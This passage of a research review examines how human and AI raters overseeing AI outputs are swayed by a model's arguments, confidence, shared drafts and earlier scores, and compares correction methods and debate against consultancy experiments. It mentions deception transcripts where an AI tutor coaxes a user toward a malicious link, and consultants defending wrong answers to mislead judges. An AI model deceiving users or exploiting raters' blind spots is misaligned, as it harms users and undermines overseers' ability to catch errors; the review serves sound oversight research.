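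The AI's confidence also didn't distinguish well between its right and wrong answers. This differs from poor calibration, where stated confidence doesn't match average accuracy. A model that is right 77% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 77% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers a person should check. Routing answers to a person on the basis of confidence requires higher confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

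GPT-5-mini's best score was about 0.81 on the whole benchmark but only about 0.5 on the transcripts that might contain deception. The researchers tried 39 ways of estimating or adjusting its confidence, and none did noticeably better on those transcripts. Recalibration can't fix this because it changes the confidence figures without adding information about which answers are wrong. This weakness matters for oversight because deception is one of the things developers most want human raters to catch.

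The same failure occurs in ordinary labelling work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes an empathy task in which the AI gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9. It was right on only 38.3% of those, hardly more than its 37.1% on the whole task. A rule that sent people only the items below 0.9 would have left most of the AI's mistakes unreviewed, and the items people received would have been barely harder than the rest. On most of the other tasks, though, confidence did help rank answers by how likely they were to be right.

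Assistance can make routing less accurate if the rule also uses the raters' confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) examined rules that keep the AI's answer unless the rater is more confident. These rules already kept the AI's answer on 60 to 70% of items, so help that mainly led raters to agree with a correct AI added little. Some of the harm from that help remained on items the AI got wrong. One kind of help also made raters more confident, so the rule chose their verdicts more often. Routing with these raters was 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, although the 95% interval ran from a 1.7-point loss to a 0.6-point gain.

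Developers could instead route items by what they are about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, all 12 web research questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed a single lookup, while the AI did better when a question required looking up several facts in a row. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed an assistant coaxing a user into finding someone's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. The researchers found these patterns by reading the items afterwards, so they are untested hypotheses. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports that routing by content caught more of the AI's mistakes than routing by how consistently the AI repeated its answer.

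### Two candidate answers

An AI can also narrow down the possible answers without choosing one. On the low-confidence items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

The gain came mainly from items that the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When its main answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant. Because people with the suggestions were no less accurate than unaided people on the items that the AI got wrong, the difference between the two gains is not evidence of over-reliance as defined here, though the paper treats it as such. People adopted the AI's suggestions in 61% of those cases, but unaided people also got four in five of these questions wrong,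 and some would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway.

The suggestions may have reduced the benefit of pooling verdicts. Without them, taking a majority of up to three people raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. With them, it raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. People who saw the same two suggestions may have made more of the same mistakes, though a difference of a few items among 122 could also be chance. In Jain and colleagues' study, where people had all seen the same evidence, taking a majority still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. The two tasks and the numbers of votes differ too much for a close comparison, but quotations plausibly leave raters more room to disagree than two ready-made answers do.

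According to the researchers, suggestions worked best when they made the answer easier to check, for example by pointing people to one possibility in a long story. They worked badly on tedious questions, where people used them to avoid the work. People also tended to favour the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

The unaided participants may also have seen AI output, because the instructions allowed them to use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The true effect of seeing a model's suggestions could therefore differ from these figures.

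### Splitting the question into parts

People who can't answer a hard question may still be able to answer parts of it. In the same study, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered them and reported its confidence in each answer. Its confidence was below 0.8 on about a fifth of the parts, and participants supplied their own answers to those. The AI then combined all the answers into a final one.

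Overall this did worse than leaving people alone. The majority of the resulting answers was right on 29.5% of the low-confidence items, compared with 35.2% for unaided people. It did better on three kinds of question, although each gain rests on a handful of items:

| Source of the questions | Items | Unaided majority | After splitting | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
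| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Transcripts with possible deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

Web research is the most promising case. A question that depends on several facts is easy to split into lookups, and people supplied nearly half of the answers. On the long stories, they supplied almost none and the resulting accuracy only equalled the AI's own, so that improvement is weak evidence about human judgement. The science questions often required considering several constraints together, and the AI sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every part.

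On the deception transcripts, the AI split up the wrong question. In one, an AI tutor gives gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten parts about weeds, groundcover and cats, none covering whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person reading the whole conversation might have noticed, but the procedure didn't collect that person's verdict. An AI that decides how to divide a task also decides what raters will look for.

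The researchers say that splitting avoids over-reliance because participants don't see the model's answers. But they also say that the screen displayed the AI's answers to the parts. If it did, participants gave these verdicts, too, after seeing the model's answers, and the method's effect on reliance is unclear.

### Advice from several AIs

Showing raters several AI advisers might help offset the mistakes of any one of them. Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed-dater would want a second date. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered first, then read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and could revise their answers. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

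Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

People were much more likely to change their minds when the advisers agreed with each other, whether or not the advisers were right. The table shows how often people switched to the majority answer of three advisers when their own first answer was different.

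| Task | Correct majority, unanimous | Correct majority, split | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

On the reoffending and dating tasks, people gave in to a unanimous panel at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Following unanimous advice more often can still be sensible because it is more likely to be correct, and in this experiment doing so raised accuracy on balance. But people showed little ability to spot when the whole panel was wrong, and their confidence rose whenever the panel agreed.

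People switched to the answer of a five-adviser panel less often when one adviser disagreed than when all five agreed. The rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. When the panel split three to two, reading the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people became less confident about income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest showing minority views clearly, but keeping panels small enough for people to weigh the reasons.

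Raters can't tell from the screen how independent the advisers are. The interface presented the trees as separate advisers, but the researchers had trained them all on samples of the same 500 cases. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent opinions, so someone who counted them as nine would also be far too sure of the answer.

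## How can verdicts given after exposure be checked and corrected?

Suppose five raters read a model's arguments for 1,000 answers and vote on whether to pass each answer. Using the rates from the five-rater example, each rater passes 88% of the 800 answers with convincing arguments and 72% of the 200 with weak ones. Overall, each rater passes 85% of the answers, and 46% of the answers pass unanimously.

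These votes could occur whether most of the answers are right or only half are. If the convincing arguments all defend right answers and the weak ones all defend wrong answers, 80% of the answers are right, and the votes help identify which ones. If convincing and weak arguments alike defend a right answer only half the time, 50% of the answers are right, and the votes don't help identify them. The raters would vote the same way in both cases because they respond to how convincing an argument is. Analyzing the votes alone therefore can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error.

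Knowing the right answers helps, but Wang shows that even then, copying and shared error can produce the same pattern of right and wrong verdicts. Suppose one AI agent proposes an answer, another reviews it, and each would be right 90% of the time alone. If a shared source of error determines both verdicts 80% of the time, both are wrong on 8.2% of tasks. If the reviewer instead copies the proposer 80% of the time, each combination of verdicts occurs just as often as under shared error. Under blind review, both are still wrong on 8.2% of tasks if they share a source of error, but on only 1% if copying was the cause.

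### What breaks the tie

One remedy is to have raters give a verdict before they see the model's explanation or draft, and another afterward. The change between the two verdicts shows how much the model's output influenced the rater. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses this method.

In Wang's simulations, teams used such pairs of verdicts to choose how to organise their reviews. When copying was common, a team that accounted for it had an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 9.8% for a team that had the same records but assumed nobody copied. Collecting the pairs cost money, though, and a team that collected none and always used blind review did slightly better once costs were included, despite an error rate of 3.5%. Wang invented the costs, so the simulations don't show which policy would do better in practice.

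Developers can also hide the model's explanation or draft from randomly chosen raters. Schroeder and colleagues could measure the effect of suggested tags only because a control group saw none. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports a similar experiment on Estimize, a site where people forecast company earnings. Seeing other people's forecasts made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate, and the site switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. Random assignment shows how exposure changes verdicts, but not whether it improves them. If blind raters pass 70% of answers and exposed raters pass 85%, the extra 15 points could be mistakes by the exposed raters, or right answers that the blind raters failed to recognise.

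A developer can measure raters' mistakes directly by mixing in answers known to be wrong, with arguments as persuasive as the model's usual ones, and counting how many the raters pass. The test also needs answers known to be right, since a rater who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Beck and colleagues likewise distinguish leaving an AI's mistake in place from changing something that was correct. They also found that annotators corrected less when they had to supply the right value themselves, so raters may notice an error but let it pass because reporting it takes work.

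The most direct check is to have experts establish the right verdict for a random sample of answers, without seeing the model's arguments or the raters' verdicts.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose exposed raters give one verdict on each of 1,000 answers and pass 85% of them, and experts check a random 100 of the 1,000. For simplicity, assume the raters passed exactly 85 of those 100.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
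|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 67 | 18 | 85 |
| Raters fail | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The raters wrongly passed 18 answers and wrongly failed 4, so they passed 14 more than the experts did. Subtracting 14 points from the overall pass rate gives a corrected rate of 71%. Its standard error depends on how much the difference between raters and experts varies from one answer to the next:

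standard error = √[(0.18 + 0.04 − 0.14²) / 100] = 0.045

This is 4.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 62% to 80%. (If the developer wants to know about the model's future answers as well, the 1,000 are themselves a sample, and the standard error rises to about 4.6 points.)

The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. Roughly 180 of the 850 answers that the raters passed are wrong, and the developer can identify them only within the sample. A developer who trains a model on all 850 will still train it on those mistakes.

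The sample also has to be random. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed a subset of items chosen because people and the AI disagreed on them. For many labels, the original annotators had missed about half of the cases in that subset. Reviewing disagreements was a good way to find mistakes, but the miss rate on disputed items can't be applied to the whole collection.

Planted errors lead to a different formula. With H and F again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that raters pass:

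true rate = (pass rate − F) / (H − F)

In the example, H is 67 out of 71 (94%) and F is 18 out of 29 (62%), so the formula again gives 71%. But if the planted errors were easier to spot than the model's own, and raters passed only 40% of them, it would give 83%. A random sample of real answers avoids this problem.

If several raters judge each answer, their votes shouldn't count as separate observations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges compare good and bad responses, then repeatedly drew panels of 100 comparisons. For one category of task, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the panels, while a test that counted each comparison once found one in 52%. This gap varied a lot between tasks, and was at most two percentage points for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

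### What the raters' verdicts add

The correction above is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few trustworthy labels with many that are easier to get. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the correction term the rectifier. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that in AI evaluation, the trustworthy labels usually come from people and the others from a machine. Here the exposed raters replace the machine, and the experts provide the trustworthy labels.

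*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased even if the cheap labels are biased, but those labels are not necessarily useful. The experts passed 71 of the 100 answers they checked, and this figure alone has a standard error of 4.5 points. Using the raters' verdicts on the other 900 answers did not reduce this error.

Giving those verdicts less weight helps a little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

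estimate = experts' pass rate in the sample + λ × (raters' pass rate elsewhere − raters' pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the raters' verdicts. The best value here is a little under 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. Experts could reach the same standard error by checking 18 more answers. The 900 exposed verdicts help so little because their correlation with the experts' verdicts is only 0.41. If it were 0.8, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

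All of this assumes that the experts are right. If they passed every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, their 71% would correspond to a true rate of only 64%, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake. Experts who read the model's argument before checking would reintroduce the bias they are supposed to measure. No verified sample exists for questions that no expert can settle.

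### Estimating the truth from the votes

Several older methods try to do without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in medical records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Applied to raters, the method can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as provisionally true. It estimates each rater's error rates from these answers, then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

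The method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, and shared exposure violates this assumption. Suppose three of five raters always copy a draft that is right 70% of the time, while the other two ignore it and are each right 90% of the time. The copiers form the majority on every item, so the method starts by treating the draft as the truth. It then estimates that the copiers never err and that the independent raters are wrong 34% of the time. Its final answers therefore match the draft and are right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for either independent rater alone.

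*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which a method that assumes judges are independent is almost certain of the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each of the three judges. The paper also proves that under some kinds of dependence, this method's error rate stays well above zero no matter how many judges are added, while a method that models the dependence correctly approaches perfect accuracy.

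Their alternative includes a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote alike. If this tendency is the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If the tendency depends on the true answer, agreement is evidence about that answer, and the rule must use pairs of votes as well as single votes. The method did better than the classical ones on three evaluation tasks with six AI judges. It still needs some assumption about which pattern of agreement goes with the truth, since the votes in the opening example fit either account.

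Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, model the joint distribution of the sources' errors and show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. This is the idea behind the effective number of raters. Such a model can also be used to weight raters. Suppose four exposed raters and one blind rater score an answer. All five have equally large errors, but the errors of any two exposed raters have a correlation of 0.6, while the blind rater's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The most precise weighted average gives the blind rater 41% of the weight and each exposed rater about 15%. Its variance is 16% lower than that of a plain average of all five scores.

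Calculating these weights requires knowing the correlations, which normally takes some items with known answers. The weights also can't remove a bias that all raters share. If the draft makes every rater, blind or exposed, score five points too high, any weighted average will also be five points too high.

Hossain and colleagues used a small trusted set to estimate judges' accuracy and find their shared errors. They found that accurate judges need not be independent. Three leading AI models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 among the ten weaker judges. If one subgroup of judges has a weakness the others lack, the average correlation across the whole panel may fall even as its majority verdicts become less reliable.

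The researchers therefore suggest using the trusted examples to choose a voting rule. They considered a simple majority, a 75% supermajority, and two rules that discount support from judges with similar errors or a known weakness. They tested this on eight factuality datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, and the procedure selected the simple majority every time. A trusted set may be more useful for ruling out a bad method than for finding a more sophisticated one.

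### Asking raters what others will say

Raters may know more about shared information than their own verdicts show. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose an essay deserves 80 points and an AI has suggested 60. Many raters see the suggestion, and each gives a score halfway between it and their own impression. If their impressions average 80, their scores average 70. Each rater then predicts the others' average score. They assume the others also saw the 60 and use their own score to estimate the others' impressions, so their predictions average 65, halfway between 60 and 70. The scores average 5 points more than the predictions, which shows that the raters' private impressions are higher than the AI's suggestion.

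Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, moves the average further in that direction. Knowing how far to move it is harder. Moving it another 5 points gives 75, which is better than 70, but the full correction would be 10 points, and calculating that requires knowing how much weight the raters gave to the suggestion. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a larger correction that doesn't require estimating the crowd's composition or skill directly. It still had a smaller expected squared error than the plain average in every setting considered. Pivoting works in the essay example because raters know what the others saw and allow for it. If they have mistaken the AI's view for their own impression, their predictions won't reveal its influence.

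Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, apply a related idea to multiple-choice questions. They show that votes and confidence together can fail to identify the correct answer. Their example asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In a model with perfectly rational respondents, two-thirds say yes to each question with 67% confidence, and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The majority is wrong about Philadelphia and right about Columbia, even though the votes and confidence are identical for both questions.

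The two questions differ in how people expect others to vote. In the model, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% say yes given that it isn't. Respondents don't know whether it is, so their predictions fall between these figures. The actual 67% is lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, 67% say yes when yes is true and only 17% would if it were false, so the actual vote for yes is higher than predicted. The rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

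Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, this rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The art questions show how shared knowledge can mislead a panel even when no AI is involved. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this knowledge once for every voter. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time.

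The rule could help with persuasive AI arguments. A rater who has spotted a subtle flaw may expect most others to miss it, while those who missed it will expect nearly everyone to agree with them. But if nobody has spotted the flaw, the rule can't reveal it, because at best it picks the right answer given the evidence respondents have. The rule is better suited to large panels. With five raters, one vote shifts the result by 20 percentage points, which can easily outweigh the gap between actual and predicted votes.

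### Watching who changes their mind

Estimates made before and after seeing advice give another clue to a person's accuracy. Zhang, in *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy*, argues that better-informed people usually move less towards advice because they see less in it to correct their own view. Weight on advice measures this movement as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 60, reads advice of 80 and then says 65 has a weight on advice of 0.25.

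Zhang's method groups people with similar first estimates, gives everyone a numerical piece of advice, and averages the revised estimates of the group that moved least. In the experiments, people guessed how much money was in a jar, and only some could see a $100 bill among the coins. According to Zhang's *Supplementary Information*, the method can fail when well-informed people don't realise that others are badly mistaken, and so put too much trust in advice based on the group's average, or when badly informed people are stubborn. If the groups' first estimates overlap too much, the method often finds only one group and stops. It also needs numerical estimates, so it can't be applied directly to pass/fail verdicts.

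None of these experiments had people rate AI outputs after reading the model's case. Prelec and colleagues used ordinary questions. In one of Zhang's studies the advice came from an AI, but participants were not judging its work. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses correlations between answers in a related way, but to combine the answers of several AI models. For AI evaluation, there is stronger evidence for prediction-powered inference and for the models of dependence that researchers have tested on AI judges. Developers who want to use exposed raters' predictions of others' votes would have to test the method themselves on a verified sample.

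### Weighting verdicts by confidence

A simpler approach gives more weight to confident raters. If their errors are independent, the natural method is to convert each rater's confidence into odds and multiply. Suppose two raters think an answer is wrong and are each 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. Three others think it is right but are each only 60% sure, or 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 81 to 3.4, or 24 to 1 against the answer, even though three of the five raters think it is right.

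Now suppose the three in favour read the model's argument and become 85% sure, while the other two don't change. The three now outweigh the two by 182 to 81, so the answer passes, even though nobody has changed their verdict and the argument may have contained no new evidence. Multiplying the three raters' odds also counts the argument three times, because it influenced all of them.

Recchia and colleagues' study of online research shows that such misplaced confidence is a realistic danger. Confidence may also be a poor guide to who is well informed. After receiving advice, Zhang's participants who had seen the $100 bill gave an average chance of 53.0% that their revised estimate was close, and those who had not seen it gave 53.1%.

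Weighting votes by confidence can still reduce errors. On the 290 questions for which Prelec and colleagues measured confidence, the surprisingly popular rule made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. These figures imply that the confidence-weighted vote made about 15% fewer errors than the majority vote. With exposed raters, it would be safer to use the confidence they stated before seeing the model's case, or to weight them by their accuracy on verified items. Weighting can also be applied to the verdicts of judges who have heard both sides of a debate.

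### AI judges and earlier scores

A developer might ask an AI judge for a second opinion on the raters' verdicts, but context can influence that judge too. In a study reported in August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71, and the share of its scores that reached the acceptance threshold of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 and 14 percentage points.

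The effect can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the prompt added the attempt number at the same time. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Ordinary anchoring would produce a larger drop for the lower number. The model may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. The experiment didn't include high earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether those would make judges too lenient.

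They also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. On another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard earlier judgements prevented that loss of accuracy, but it didn't reduce the effect of earlier scores in a separate test on a numerical task. Telling the model to reason step by step made the effect on that task larger. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is more reliable than asking the model to ignore them. (All eight models are old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.)

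### Writing the criteria first

Raters can also commit to criteria instead of a verdict. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that experts set the criteria and an AI checks each response against them. The experts write short items called nuggets and mark each as something a response must have, should have or should avoid. In Dietz's example, an expert reading about the avocado trade notes a rise in crime linked to the fruit's popularity. The AI turns the note into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico, then checks every response for answers.

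The strictest version would have experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. Dietz instead lets them read outputs as they write, because people find it hard to list everything that matters without examples. The outputs appear in random order and without the names of the systems, and experts get no suggestions from the AI until they have highlighted a passage or made a note. This prevents the AI from proposing the criteria, but not from influencing them. If several systems make the same plausible false claim, an expert who doesn't recognise it as false could list it as something every good response must include.

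Bias can also enter later, because the tool shows experts which responses match a nugget before they settle its wording, and then shows how the nuggets rank the systems. Experts can change the category weights if they disagree with the ranking. Seeing these results helps them catch badly worded criteria, but it could also lead them to adjust the criteria until a system that impressed them ranks first. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no experiment, so it is not yet known whether criteria written this way produce more accurate verdicts than blind rating. A developer could test this by having experts check a random sample of the AI's matches and comparing the resulting scores with blind verdicts on the same responses.

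## Do judges do better when they hear both sides, and how should their verdicts be combined?

A model that argues for only one answer also selects the evidence that raters see. In the treaty example, the model's account of the ratification could contain only true sentences and still leave out the clause that delayed the treaty's entry into force from 1910 to 1912. All five raters would miss the clause, because nothing on the screen would prompt them to look for it. Most readers in *Critical or Compliant?* overlooked missing steps for the same reason.

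In a debate, a second model argues for 1912 and can quote the clause, so the judge doesn't have to think of what is missing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the original argument for debate, which is that it rewards honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

An opponent can correct the slant of a one-sided case, but judges who read the same debate still aren't independent of each other. If neither debater mentions the clause, no judge learns of it, and adding judges won't help. Dietrich and List's result about jurors who hear the same evidence applies here too.

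### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people arguments for two possible answers to a question about a story. The arguments did not make people more accurate, although short passages picked out by other people did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added counter-arguments. Judges who saw only the story and selected passages chose the right answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not significant. These judges had up to five minutes with the story for each verdict, so they could look for the answer themselves.

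Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had read it and could quote short excerpts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). The consultants quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain the difference. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

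When GPT-4 replaced the students, judges were about equally accurate after debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, so its consultancies misled few people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate using the same kind of hidden text, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

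Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes also shows which errors a larger panel could correct. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. Every other judge of the same debate would have lacked that evidence too. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater did make, and a second judge might well have noticed it. (Some mistakes belong to both groups.)

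### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Unlike these obscure science-fiction stories, the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) was one on which judges already had opinions. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The judges first decided whether a factual claim was true, such as one about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical masks. They then joined either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy, which was wrong about half the time. They could ask questions for three rounds before giving a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

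| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. According to the paper's summary, the improvement was greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The groups differed in how they reacted to consultants, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

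The paper also reports results separately for right and wrong consultants. When its figures are combined, a consultant who was right raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who was wrong lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges therefore accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, much like the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who read one-sided explanations. Judges with mainstream views followed a wrong consultant 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were warier of anything that sounded like expert advice.

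These figures also suggest that a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would leave judges more accurate than the debates did, if judges kept reacting to consultants in the same way. Experimenters make consultants defend wrong answers half the time to learn what would happen if a model were trying to mislead people. A typical user isn't in that position, although *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultants who are wrong half the time therefore doesn't show that it would improve verdicts on a model that is usually right.

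*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison for AI judges, because its consultant doesn't have to defend an answer it believes to be wrong. Debate helped in that study only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge could, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

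Rahman and colleagues found that debate's main advantage was misleading fewer people. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right verdict into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not significantly better at correcting judges who started out wrong. Among those who were very sure of a wrong answer, consultancy corrected more (42% compared with 33%), though the difference could be due to chance.

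Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies. But in Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers gave less accurate probabilities than those who didn't, though the model in that study was right 75% of the time.

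### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with people, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted their paper this year. They analysed the answers of 507 participants in five versions of the experiment, which covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. They also gave their confidence in this second choice.

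Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy version, they instead questioned one copy, which defended a statement that could be true or false. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, removing some at random where necessary. They had also written each false specific statement to fit the false general belief. Accuracy before the debate was therefore low partly by design, and is weak evidence of how well ordinary raters would do.

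The 92 people in the main debate group were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the groups were small, and the 95% interval for that difference is about −6 to 24 points.

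The parts of the study about panels provide stronger evidence. In these, people also read a debate and gave a verdict alone before talking to anyone. The table shows how many people in each group changed their answers.

| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
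| Read a debate, before discussing it with a person's two AI partners | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

In the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the headline figure of 16 points, but it is based on 324 people and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The combined figures show the same pattern as the COVID-19 experiment. Debate corrected 35% of the people who were wrong at first, and consultancy corrected 41%. But only 16% of those who were right at first gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised average confidence by 16 points, from 57 to 73 out of 100, without making people more accurate. In the main debate group, confidence rose by 10 points.

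In a fourth debate group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues still take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

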